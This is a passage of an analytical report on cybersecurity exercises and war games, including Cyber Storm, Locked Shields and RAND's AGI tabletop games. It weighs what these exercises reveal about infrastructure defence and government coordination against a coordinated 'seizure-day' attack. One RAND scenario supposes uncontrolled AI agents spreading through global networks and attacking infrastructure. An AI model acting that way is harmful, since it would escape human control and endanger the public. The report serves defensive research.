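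In the same round, staff from the cloud providers sat with exercise control, ready to help customers, and received far fewer enquiries than they expected. This could be a sign of poor coordination or of good preparation. The customers may have been slow to ask, but CISA notes that some had not yet discovered a cloud problem when play ended, and others may have had enough expertise to manage alone. Many companies also buy cloud services through a reseller and would call the reseller first.

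In August 2026 CISA announced a tenth round of Cyber Storm for that autumn, with about 2,000 participants. CISA had published no findings by early December. The reports on the eighth and ninth rounds each appeared about five months after the exercise, so a report on an autumn exercise would probably not come out until spring 2027.

### Recognising that separate incidents are one attack

Most players in 2006 treated each incident as a separate event, even though they knew they were in a national exercise about a cyberattack. A real duty officer who sees a payment system fail has much less reason to suspect that trouble at an airport has the same cause.

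Coincidental failures make it harder to judge whether an attack is under way. At least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026, according to The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026), from causes that included an old software bug and ageing equipment. An official who assumed that every such cluster was an attack would raise many false alarms. To tell an attack from a coincidence, analysts need technical evidence from several victims, which each victim has to release.

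By 2022 the government was better at combining that evidence. During Cyber Storm VIII, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency wrote a joint warning with their counterparts in Canada, Australia, Britain and New Zealand. No earlier round had produced one. This was an observed outcome, since the agencies had to agree on a description of the threat and on advice to companies. But the conditions were favourable, because the agencies knew an exercise was under way, and British and Canadian players dealt with an invented company that planners had placed in both countries.

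In 2024, some organisations learned about incidents elsewhere and adjusted their own response. The participating countries exchanged enough information to know roughly what was happening to each other, but not enough to understand the whole campaign, partly because companies' technical details were often too sensitive to send abroad.

This problem has mostly persisted under different names. In 2006 the department wrote about "correlation" of incidents, and in 2024 CISA wrote about situational awareness and understanding of the campaign. The channels for combining evidence have improved, but the published findings do not give the time between the second incident and the moment when someone connected it to the first, which would settle whether the problem persists. Exercise control could easily record that time because it knows when it released each inject. It could also add a few unrelated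 faults to the script to see whether players wrongly blame them on the attacker.

### Who is in charge

In 2006 the federal government had no detailed national plan for a large cyber incident. It wrote a first version of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in 2010 and tested it that September in Cyber Storm III. The plan sets out which agencies do what and how they should work together.

Two years later FEMA devoted National Level Exercise 2012, a series of linked events for senior officials and emergency managers, to cyberattacks with physical consequences. Those consequences raised the question of who directs each part of the response, which a purely technical exercise could avoid. If a cyberattack cuts off a city's water, the cyber plan and the ordinary disaster plan both apply, and the state governor, FEMA and the cyber agencies may each have a reasonable claim to direct part of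 the response.

A 2016 presidential directive divided leadership of the federal response. The Justice Department, through the FBI, leads the investigation of the attackers; Homeland Security, through CISA, leads the help to victims; and the Director of National Intelligence leads the intelligence work. For a significant incident, these agencies are supposed to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group with others involved in the response. The government rewrote the national plan that year to match, and CISA released a draft revision for comment in December 2024.

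There are sensible reasons for the division. The FBI has investigative powers that CISA lacks, and intelligence officers have secret sources that neither would want to manage. Specialist departments know their own industries, which is why each sector has a federal "risk management agency", such as the Agriculture Department for food. But a victim may have to deal with several of these bodies in the middle of a crisis. In an example from Cyber Storm IX, a state with attacks on its tax, health and transport departments might have to report separately to the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Homeland Security or Transportation departments.

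Participants in 2024 wanted a single place to report and considered CISA the logical choice. CISA wrote the account of their views, which is a reason for caution about their stated preference for CISA. The duplication in reporting is easier to establish, because anyone can compare the agencies' rules. Participants and the risk management agencies also agreed that most of these agencies lack the knowledge and staff to coordinate a technical response. Giving them a larger role would therefore require more money as well as a clearer plan.

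The two latest published rounds show how far participants have adopted the plan. In 2022 the agencies formed the coordination group, and its members held several conference calls a day. Yet CISA found that national plans had only limited influence on what companies did. In 2024 an interagency committee recommended forming the group, but the exercise ended before players could see it fully at work. The planners had set the end date in advance, so this doesn't show that the government had become slower or that the group would need more than three days in a real crisis.

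A real disagreement among officials over the severity of a simulated attack in 2024 is clearer evidence. CISA and its partners used a standard scoring system and rated the attack "High", but the interagency committee thought its sheer size should make it "Severe". A real shortage of available staff also kept some important agencies from contributing to the "High" rating.

Leadership has improved on paper and, to a lesser extent, in practice. The government now has a plan and has shown that it can convene the group at the centre of it. But many companies don't know the plan, and those that do are unsure what help they would get. Geller (2026) reports in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that the main aim of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a new industry coalition, is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis.

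In a seizure-day attack, the division of leadership matters mostly in the first hours, when somebody has to decide whether a set of failures is a technical emergency or an attack on the government. None of the three lead agencies has sole authority over that decision. But a utility can start repairing its own network without a decision from Washington, and a small group would find it harder to disable a divided leadership than a single office.

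### Sharing information in time

Complaints about slow information sharing appear throughout the series, and in 2022 CISA wrote of "continuing challenges" at every level of the response. The 2024 report describes specific problems. Agencies spent too long debating how sensitive information was, even when much of it came from public sources. Some company employees with security clearances still could not get secret warnings. The sector warning centres, which collect reports from companies and alert the rest of an industry, sometimes passed a member's information to the government and were then told not to share it with other members.

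Information also moved slowly from companies to agencies. Companies had to consult lawyers and managers before reporting an incident, and many saw little benefit in doing so. Players who did report one received no follow-up. The exercise itself may have caused this, since the FBI, for example, lacked the resources to take part as fully as planned. But a real attack on many sectors would also produce more reports than agencies could answer quickly, so the lack of follow-up may have been realistic even if the planners didn't intend it.

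Some problems lay within single organisations. Several found that their main way of communicating had failed and that they had no backup on record. The script may have caused the failure, but it did not cause the lack of a backup, a fault that GridEx players have also found in the electricity industry. A company can fix it cheaply with a list of telephone numbers and an agreement about when to use them.

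One success came during Cyber Storm VIII, when intelligence agencies held a secret companion exercise called Ice Storm. They sent unclassified versions of their findings to the ordinary players, who used them in their response. Participants' complaints in 2024 suggest that this method has not become routine, although a different set of companies took part that year and may have had higher expectations.

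Evidence from outside the exercises supports the complaints. CISA cites a 2023 GAO review of 14 federal agencies and 7 other bodies, in which 13 of the 21 reported that limits on sharing classified or sensitive information were a problem. They were describing their normal work, not their response to a scenario designed by exercise planners.

Information sharing is therefore the problem that has most clearly persisted, and it could get worse. Since 2015 a federal law has protected companies from some legal claims when they share data about threats with each other or with the government. *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that Congress had not renewed the law by early November 2026 and that it was due to expire in December. Participants in 2024 already named legal liability as a reason for hesitating to share information.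 Without the law's protection, lawyers would probably take longer to approve a report.

### What fails next when one service fails

Cyber Storm includes cascading failures, but the planners script them. HSToday describes the chain in the ninth round, and each step is plausible. An attacker entered networks modelled on those of food companies, deliveries from factories to shops slowed, and grocers could not process payments. News reports of delays and errors then confused the public.

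The US Army's Jack Voltaic exercises focus on how sectors depend on each other. The Army Cyber Institute at West Point held the first in New York in 2016, followed by one in Houston in 2018 and one in 2020 with Charleston and Savannah, two cities whose ports the Army uses to send equipment abroad. The researchers chose to work with cities because local officials and companies would have to deal with the first effects of an attack. The exercises matter to the Army because it cannot move a brigade overseas without civilian railways, roads, electricity and port terminals.

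In the 2020 exercise, planners scripted disruption to civilian services, and participants worked out how it would affect the city and the Army's shipments. Their answers are more useful than a national planner's guess. A port manager, for example, may know that the terminal can load ships without its booking system for six hours but not for two days, because by then staff would have lost track of the containers. That is still a prediction about one port. To estimate how a failure would spread through a country, a researcher would need to collect many such predictions and check some against real stoppages.

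The European Union's Cyber Europe works on a much larger scale. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has run it since 2010, and it normally concentrates on one sector and tests cooperation between countries. The June 2022 exercise focused on health. On the first day, false laboratory results circulated and an attack hit hospital networks. On the second day, the attackers threatened to publish patients' records, and the incident escalated, as scripted, into a crisis for the whole EU.

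The June 2024 round simulated attacks on European energy companies during a dispute with an invented foreign power. It also involved digital infrastructure and public administration, and brought together 30 national cybersecurity agencies and more than 1,000 experts. The planners again chose which services would fail.

Part of Cyber Europe depends on the players' skill. Technical teams analyse material such as records from an attacked computer, and may or may not work out what happened. They then explain their findings to national crisis officials, who share an account of events with other governments. An organiser could measure how often a correct technical finding reaches other governments accurately. That would be useful evidence about recognising a single attack across borders, but it would not show whether a power cut in one country would stop hospitals from working in the next.

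| | Jack Voltaic | Cyber Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One or two cities | One sector across many countries |
| First failure | Scripted | Scripted |
| Failure in the next sector | Local staff predict it, or planners script it | Mostly scripted |
| What players can show | Which local services depend on each other | Whether technical teams and governments reach the same picture |

A simpler exercise comes closer to showing a cascade. In 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a national drill for drinking water and wastewater utilities. In the scenario, the utilities lost their telecommunications and internet connections, including email, cloud services and remote access to their control systems. They could discuss the problem in a tabletop exercise or practise running their own plants by hand.

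In the practical version, the organisers script only the first failure, and the second depends on what happens at the plant. The cascade stops if the staff can keep the water running without the internet. If they can't, for example because nobody remembers how to operate a valve, the utility has found a real way for a telecommunications failure to cause a water failure. The drill was too short to show what would happen if the night shift failed to arrive or the treatment chemicals ran low. But the design is good, and organisers could extend it to a full day at a few volunteer plants.

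They could begin to estimate P(water fails | telecommunications fail) this way, but they would need to know how many plants tried, how many succeeded, and how long each one lasted. Neither Jack Voltaic nor Cyber Europe provides these figures.

### Two readings of the recurring findings

Exercises have produced similar findings for nearly twenty years, with different scenarios and players. This may be because coordination really is weak and would fail in a real attack, or because planners design exercises to bring out coordination problems and so always find some. Cyber Storm's stated aims favour the second explanation. The four objectives of the ninth round concerned response and collaboration, roles, information sharing and national policy, and seven of its eight findings fall under the same headings.

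The size of the exercises strengthens this suspicion. Suppose that 200 organisations take part and each has an independent 2 percent chance of being unable to find the right contact. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. If each had a 20 percent chance, it would be almost exactly 100 percent. A report that "some organisations" could not find a contact would therefore be nearly certain in both cases, even though each organisation is ten times as likely to fail in the second.

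CISA's reports mostly use words such as "some", "several" and "many", so they rarely help a reader choose between these cases. The testimonials are also imprecise. A state official told CISA that Cyber Storm had improved the agency's posture "tenfold", but posture has no natural unit of measurement.

Some of the evidence still supports the first reading well. Organisations outside any exercise told the GAO that limits on sharing hindered them, and a planner's wish to find problems can't explain that. Nor can it explain overlapping reporting rules or unread contracts. As in GridEx, advance notice also made coordination easier than it would be in reality. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky write that exercises revealed people missing from the documented process for reporting incidents, a gap that could have slowed a real response.

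Information sharing would very likely be slow in a real attack, since independent evidence supports what the exercises found. Confusion about leadership is also likely, but the 2022 round showed that officials can form the central group when they need to. Of the three problems, the evidence is weakest on recognising that separate incidents are part of one attack. Players did this badly in 2006, but later reports have no comparable measurements, and a real attack that disabled many institutions within an hour would be much easier to notice than incidents scattered over three days.

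Better measurement would narrow the disagreement. West and Gologorsky suggest testing the same skills in comparable exercises. In their example, an analyst completes a task with 50 percent accuracy in four hours and later completes a similar one with 75 percent accuracy in three. CISA could measure coordination in the same way by giving twenty organisations the same two linked incidents in every round and publishing how many reported them, how long the reports took and when an analyst connected the two. The shared criteria for exercises that Kathy Hsu proposes in FedScoop would allow similar comparisons between agencies and companies.

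Even good figures on coordination would not show that a slow response means a successful attack. Poor coordination prolongs a disruption when organisations need something from each other, such as a warning, a spare part or permission to reconnect, but it matters much less when each can recover alone. A bank that restores its computers from its own backups can reopen before the agencies have agreed on a severity score, while a water company waiting for its telephone lines may lose days because of poor coordination.

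## War games that test how leaders decide

Most players in GridEx and Cyber Storm would repair networks or pass on warnings in a real attack. But in a national crisis, their political superiors may have to decide whether to retaliate against a foreign state, shut down networks that still work, or send troops abroad while ports at home are disrupted. Players rehearse these decisions in war games for decision-makers. They hear a briefing on an attack, argue about what it means and recommend a response, while the organisers note what they choose and why.

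In these games, the briefing specifies the technical damage, as in the GridEx executive tabletop, and only the response can vary. Taiwan's Office of the President described a government tabletop as having "scenarios, but no scripts". Officials had no prepared notes and proposed countermeasures on the spot, first to hostile acts short of war and then to a situation on the verge of conflict. Such a session might show that two ministers each expect the other to order an evacuation.

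### Members of Congress against an AI attacker

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a war game for the US House of Representatives committees on homeland security and on competition with China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names five of the players: the Republicans Eli Crane, Michael Guest and Michael McCaul, and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández. They played the US government against an AI agent that stood in for China. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to its own account, *Red Kraken*.

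The game's stated subject was what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software. In the scenario, set in summer 2027, China holds a huge military exercise around Taiwan and in effect quarantines the island. US analysts suspect that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. The players had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving forces would deter China or make the crisis worse. US intelligence agencies had assessed earlier in the year that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to Defense One.

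Each side had a limited number of tokens to place on ten "attack surfaces". Five were traditional targets, such as ports and freight rail, and five concerned newer risks, such as stolen credentials and the manipulation of AI systems. A side won a surface if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. CSIS describes three moves.

| Move | US team | AI attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spread its defences over transport and AI systems | Concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days |
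| 2 | Protected the main transport hubs but left key commercial services exposed | Returned to the ports and also attacked logistics software and IT suppliers |
| 3 | Continued to defend a broad range of targets | Attacked undefended AI software that helps to schedule and route cargo |

The rules made it very likely that the attacker would succeed somewhere. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the attacker can see the defender's tokens before placing its own. However the defender arranges them, at least one of the ten surfaces has three or fewer, so the attacker can win it with six. If the defender puts three on every surface, the attacker can win five. The attacker's success in disrupting something is therefore weak evidence about American defences. The players also left commercial services and logistics software exposed, which is more informative because they could have defended them.

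The same arithmetic is less favorable to someone planning a seizure-day attack, who in this example would need 60 tokens to win all ten surfaces, twice as many as the defender. The AI attacker could concentrate on a few weak points because it aimed to delay American forces, and rail and aviation kept running during the port disruption. A group that wants to disable many institutions at once cannot attack only the weakest. A common-mode failure could change this, since one shared component might give access to several surfaces for the tokens needed to win one, but that depends on the software that real institutions use.

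CSIS does not explain how a lead in tokens became three to five days of disruption at the ports, so that figure is best treated as a scripted outcome. The organisers reasonably point out that a three-day delay may matter even if the port recovers completely, if troops and munitions have to leave through it that week. How much a delay helps the attacker depends on what else is happening at the time, which would also be true on the day of an attempt to take power.

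CSIS also concluded that the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. One session cannot show this, because nobody knows what Beijing would have done in the same position. A better test would give the agent the early moves of a past Chinese campaign that was not in its training data, then compare its next moves with the hackers'. The agent did adapt to the players' choices, which makes a game harder to win by memorising a script.

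The organisers want Congress to fund more games with AI agents, use them to test draft laws, and renew the information-sharing law for longer periods. They also want the government to map the commercial software that military transport depends on, and to require contractors to keep backups and procedures for working by hand. The advice on software follows fairly naturally from the players' choices. The advice to fund more games comes from CSIS, which runs them and names itself as a suitable partner for Congress.

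McCaul also concluded that Taiwan is "ill-prepared" militarily and in cyber defence, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). He may be right, but the game could not test Taiwan's preparations because its two sides were Washington and Beijing, with no Taiwanese team. Reporters had to leave before play began so that the players could speak candidly. Outsiders therefore depend on accounts from the organisers and participants.

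### Pressure that stops short of war

A second simulation of a Taiwan crisis received coverage in October. In *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the organisers argue that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and put pressure on Taipei without starting open military conflict. Such attacks are difficult for leaders because each incident may look too small to justify a military response, while their combined effect may be enough to change Taiwan's policy.

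*Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025) makes a similar argument about fuel. Its publisher, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), is a Washington think tank that has held war games in Taiwan. FDD expects Beijing to begin with regulatory pressure and coast guard inspections, combined with cyber measures, rather than a sudden blockade or invasion. The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks if the designers of a game share the analysts' expectations.

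Slow pressure also differs from a seizure-day attack in how long the attacker's role can stay unclear. A foreign state can keep its part in the disruption ambiguous for months and still benefit, but a group that wants to govern has to tell people to obey it, which soon makes at least some of its members visible.

### RAND's exercises on AI crises

The research organisation RAND has run by far the most sessions of this kind. Girven counts 52 sessions on its Infinite Potential platform in about a year, using nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. The scenarios concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that often means AI able to match people at every intellectual task. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

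Published results cover only some of them. The table includes one scenario about a virus, for comparison.

| Scenario | Sessions | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents, United States | 4 | 50 |
| Criminal misuse of a government-backed AI model, Germany, the Netherlands and France | 3 | 45 to 60 |
| Release of an AI-designed virus | 10 | 119 |

The first of these is the most relevant to infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that RAND held over two months, starting in spring 2025. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. They first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks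 had occurred worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible.

In all four sessions, the players began by trying to work out who had done it. Their preferred responses depended heavily on the answer:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
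- If an AI agent was acting without human control, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

A government could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could be worse than a slow decision. But the players also worried about further attacks, and their uncertainty about these pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive preventive measures.

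They then looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But in every session players questioned whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines, and they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable.

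In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's networks. Many thought an effective response might now be nearly impossible. The players also asked for secure communications, backup systems and a response plan. These requests are more useful than their view of the response, because RAND had scripted the spread and the measures would also help in less extreme attacks.

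All four groups discussed attribution, the task of identifying the attacker, but this was almost guaranteed because RAND's briefing withheld the attacker's identity and invited players to consider attribution. The players' reasons for caring about it are better evidence, since they could see without RAND's prompting that they could not both form a coalition with China and mobilise against it.

A separate set of CSIS games had a similar result. CSIS put US policymakers through a simulated deadly cyberattack and concluded that they had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*). In both the China and the Russia scenarios, doubt about who had attacked held players back from retaliating quickly, according to the report as reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025). One player said they needed to "hurry up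 and wait", meaning take forceful action while stalling for time to find the culprit.

The European exercises could be a useful comparison because the attackers were criminals. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) placed 15 to 20 senior officials in each country in the role of cabinet members. Criminals in the scenario were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The cabinet has to consider whether to restrict a product its own government supports, which is a different problem from deciding whether to retaliate against a nuclear power.

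### The case for learning from games

Defenders of war games point out that no leader has yet faced most of these crises, such as losing power, ports and telephones in the same hour, so historians have few cases to compare. Smith and colleagues argue that a game is useful when researchers don't yet know which factors matter or how they are related, and they cite Edward Parson's 1996 essay *What Can You Learn from a Game?* in support. Notes from the RAND sessions, for example, showed that the same country could be an enemy or a necessary partner, depending on who had launched the attack. Beforehand, a researcher might have expected players to disagree mainly about how severe a response should be.

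Four groups may be enough to find conflicts between plans. If one player notices that two plans need the same ships, anyone can check whether that is true, however unusual the player is. The number of groups matters much more for estimating how often leaders would retaliate or how long they would wait.

A public game also lets outsiders examine its assumptions. Before its own simulation of an invasion of Taiwan, CSIS (2023) complained that earlier unclassified studies were too narrow or too loosely structured, and that the public could not inspect classified games. CSIS based its rules partly on historical data and operations research, the mathematical study of how to use limited resources. A reader who doubts a result can look for the rule that produced it, which is impossible if an umpire decided each battle by private judgement.

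### Small samples and unusual players

Critics mostly object to treating the players' choices as predictions. If real governments would delay retaliation only half the time, all four groups in an exercise would still choose to delay in about one of every sixteen exercises. Players in the same group also influence each other, so four groups of a dozen people produce four decisions rather than 48 independent ones, and one persuasive player can determine a group's decision.

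The players in RAND's games may not have decided as real leaders would. Of the 50 people in its four sessions, 7 were current or former senior government principals and 10 were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior. In the third session, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and none was a principal. RAND sensibly chose a variety of people to get a wide range of ideas, but someone who has never ordered a military strike may be bolder or more cautious than a real defence secretary.

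Students are even further from the people they portray. Graduate students at George Mason University played the leaders of Taiwan, Japan and the United States in the Schar Strategic Gaming Project's *Crisis Simulation* of 2026. Its main aim was to let them try out the theories they had studied, and a game that does this very well can still be a poor guide to what a president would do.

Even experienced players know that nobody will die and that they will go home in two hours. They don't have to explain a mistake to voters, and their families aren't in the blacked-out city. It's hard to say how this changes their decisions, because fear might make a real leader act too soon or refuse to act until every adviser agreed.

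### Designers' choices and repeated games

The designers' choices may matter more than the players'. The Independent describes an earlier Taiwan game for the House China committee in which players could not telephone Xi Jinping or his generals to calm the crisis, so the game could not show whether they would have negotiated. The allies were alienated, and the Americans had to fight almost alone. The committee also hoped that members would leave with particular convictions, and an organiser with that aim has a reason to choose a scenario that supports them.

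One remedy is to run the game many times and change one condition at a time. CSIS ran a game about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan 26 times and varied, among other things, how far China was willing to escalate, according to its *Report Launch*. If a result appears at every level of escalation, critics can't attribute it to the choice of one starting level. But this game was not about cyberattacks.

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer applied a similar method to cyber conflict in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a study with 580 players. Groups acted as the leaders of a country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a group had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command systems and whether its own systems were vulnerable to hacking. This produced four versions of the crisis, so they could compare groups that differed in what they knew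 about cyber weapons.

The greater danger came from groups that were confident because they had a way into the rival's systems, which gave them an incentive to plan more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Fear of a cyber weakness did not give groups an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Vulnerability had the smaller effect of encouraging leaders to delegate authority in advance or automate the response, so that losing contact with the capital would not prevent it.

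These results are stronger evidence than a single session can provide, but the 580 players decided in groups, so they did not make 580 independent decisions. If the average group had five members, there were about 116 groups, or 29 for each version. For a choice that about half of the groups made, a difference of less than about 26 percentage points between two versions could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore better at detecting large effects of cyber weapons on leaders' choices than small ones. It also cannot show whether real leaders would behave like the players, because repeating the game does not correct an error shared by every session.

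AI agents could make war games much easier to repeat. A researcher could run the July game a thousand times with AI on both sides and vary the warning time or the number of tokens. This would be a good way to find out how much the rules determine the result. However, every run would record the AI model's decisions rather than those of members of Congress.

### Paralysis of government

The games provide fairly good evidence that uncertainty about an attacker can delay retaliation. Players in both the RAND and CSIS exercises concluded that retaliation should wait, and their reasons would be just as good in a real attack. The games are much weaker evidence that uncertainty would paralyse a government, because RAND's players still found protective measures they could recommend at once.

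The usual format also leaves out a more direct form of paralysis, in which leaders cannot meet. RAND's players sit together, with a facilitator who acts as the National Security Advisor, an expert who briefs them and a list of options from their staff. In a seizure-day attack, officials might be unable to find each other, or might receive contradictory orders from two people who both claim to be in charge. A game that begins with everyone in the room cannot estimate the probability that an attack would keep leaders from meeting, although it may help to estimate what they would decide if they could meet. The delegation that Schneider and her colleagues observed matters here because officials who already have authority to act can respond without a meeting.

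None of these cyber games included a domestic group trying to take power. China was the opponent in both Taiwan games of 2026. The attackers in the European exercises were criminals, and the AI agents in RAND's scenario had no known motive. The Sociable describes another RAND game, Inverted Rook, about a coordinated attack on American infrastructure, but its premise was a conflict overseas. The omission matters because players facing a foreign enemy can assume that the army, the police and the other people at the table are on their side.

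The five tabletop exercises that most closely matched a domestic threat had a different weakness. They assumed that an authoritarian candidate had won the presidency, and such a president would already control the executive branch and have little need to disable it with a cyberattack. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, a forum post, quotes a podcast's description of the exercises, which Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal institute, organised to test the resilience of democratic institutions. The 175 participants included Republicans, Democrats and independents, among them veterans of earlier administrations.

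An organiser could combine the two subjects by putting the players in separate rooms, limiting their telephone calls and giving one player a secret reason to support the plotters. Half the groups could have working communications, while the other half had none for the first hour. The organiser could then record how long each group took to agree on who was lawfully in charge, and how many players obeyed a false order before the group agreed.

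## Locked Shields: live attacks on the networks of an invented country

In Locked Shields, a service fails only if the red team's attack gets past the blue team defending it or the blue team breaks the service itself. The organisers do not set the damage as they would in a war game, so an outage is an observed outcome, unlike those in GridEx or Cyber Storm.

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) runs Locked Shields from Tallinn every year. Estonia and Sweden held a forerunner in 2008, as Rain Ottis notes in *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (2024). Four nations and 60 people took part in the 2010 round, Kovacs reports in *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). In April 2026, more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, in 16 teams.

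### How the exercise works

Each blue team plays a rapid reaction team that has come to help Berylia, an invented ally under sustained cyberattack. It defends systems including a power grid, a 5G telephone network, satellite links and the software that commanders use in battle. In 2026 the organisers added an election system, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Most of the computers are virtual machines, simulated on larger computers, but the organisers also connect some real equipment for systems such as power and water. The red team works in Tallinn, while most blue teams stay in their own countries and connect remotely.

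Every blue team starts with an identical copy of the network. The red team follows a campaign plan with timed objectives and tries to attack all the teams equally. If one blue team does better than another, the organisers can therefore attribute most of the difference to the defenders. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes a smaller exercise modelled on Locked Shields, in which the red team followed a set scenario so that it would attack the teams equally.

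Blue teams' scores depend partly on whether their services work. Programs check whether each service is available, and staff playing ordinary employees check whether it is usable. A mail server might pass the automated check even though nobody can open an attachment. Blue teams lose points when the red team steals or alters data. They gain points for situation reports, forensic work (finding out what an intruder did), legal advice and answers to the media. They may not attack the red team or disconnect their systems from the network.

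CCDCOE reported about 8,000 attacks over two days in 2026. Ottis gives the same figure for 2024, when there were 18 teams, and The Stack's *Finland wins NATO cyber exercise Locked Shields* (2022) gives it for 2022, when there were 24. If these are totals for the whole exercise, the number of attacks per team rose from about 330 in 2022 to 500 in 2026. The total has probably stayed steady because it reflects how many attacks the organisers can schedule, so it is a poor guide to the threat outside the exercise. It also counts attempts, and CCDCOE's announcement did not include the number that succeeded.

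### What the scores reward

CCDCOE names the three highest-scoring teams but shares the full results only with participants, though some nations disclose their own place. The Latvian and Singaporean team came first in 2026, according to *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026), an account by the telecoms company LMT of its staff's part in the win. Szöllősy's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that the Hungarian and Korean team came ninth.

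The most detailed public figures come from Tammsoo's master's thesis, *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (2026). Tammsoo interviewed members of four anonymous teams from the 2024 round and obtained their scores from the official report. In the table, "written work" is the total points for situation reports, threat intelligence, forensics, legal advice and public communication. "Lost to attacks" is the total penalties for successful attacks on computers, networks and websites. The total score also includes a few small adjustments.

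| Team | People | Availability | Usability | Written work | Lost to attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 205 | 16,463 | 10,371 | 41,652 | 4,658 | 63,053 |
| J | 285 | 15,634 | 9,752 | 41,265 | 4,291 | 62,527 |
| H | 240 | 14,908 | 8,411 | 41,360 | 9,610 | 55,069 |
| F | 118 | 16,368 | 9,120 | 35,224 | 6,361 | 54,003 |
| Average of all 18 | – | 15,420 | 8,667 | 39,277 | 8,938 | 54,246 |

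Written work earned the average team about 62 percent of its positive points, and keeping services available earned only about 24 percent. A team's rank can therefore be misleading about how well it resisted attacks. Team H kept its services less available than Team F did and lost about 50 percent more points to attacks, but it finished higher because its lawyers and analysts did much better. Team P won the exercise but would have finished behind Team J without the points for legal advice.

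The mix is reasonable for training, since a government under attack needs lawyers and press officers. But a reader who wants to know whether the power stayed on needs the separate scores, which the public doesn't normally see.

The four teams were probably better than most. The average for all 18 teams implies that the other 14 lost an average of about 9,700 points to attacks, slightly more than the weakest of the four lost. Teams that did badly may have been less willing to give interviews. CCDCOE ran its own survey in 2025 on similar questions, and very few people replied.

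In 2025 the organisers redesigned the scoring to reward "collaboration and resilience", according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). The announcement did not give the number of points for either or explain how judges would measure them. In *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Max Smeets and Brita Achberger write that early rounds gave extra points for helping other teams, but that the organisers found this hard to measure and to reconcile with a competition.

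Points for resilience could be more useful if they depend on how fast a team restores a lost service, because an estimate of a seizure-day attack needs that information. For now, the scoring change mostly makes years harder to compare. If the average score rose between 2024 and 2025, the defenders might have improved, or the new rules might have made points easier to earn.

### Which systems failed and how fast teams recovered

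News reports on Locked Shields often begin with a list of disasters in Berylia. In 2022 these included critical disruption to water purification, the power grid and the central bank. Such lists describe the scenario for the exercise rather than what the teams lost.

The 2024 scores give a rough idea of the real losses. The average team lost 3,703 points to successful attacks on computer systems, compared with 2,659 for network equipment and 2,576 for websites. The scores don't show how many services were lost, for how many hours, or how many teams lost power or telephones.

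*Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises* (Maennel, 2017), an earlier thesis, has much better information about an attack on one system, the controls of an airport fuelling station in the 2017 round. The red team tried to make the station spill its fuel, and all 19 blue teams had an identical copy of the system.

| Result | Teams |
|---|---|
| All the fuel spilled | 4 |
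| The spill started but the team stopped it in time | 2 |
| No spill | 13 |

These results are good evidence about common-mode failure. More than two-thirds of the 19 teams prevented any spill, even though all the teams began with the same equipment and weaknesses, and an attack that worked against one unmodified copy should have worked against every other. The successful teams had changed their systems or noticed the attack early enough, and the result depended heavily on what each team did. A real organisation with the same equipment might do worse, because it might have no warning and no reason to change anything.

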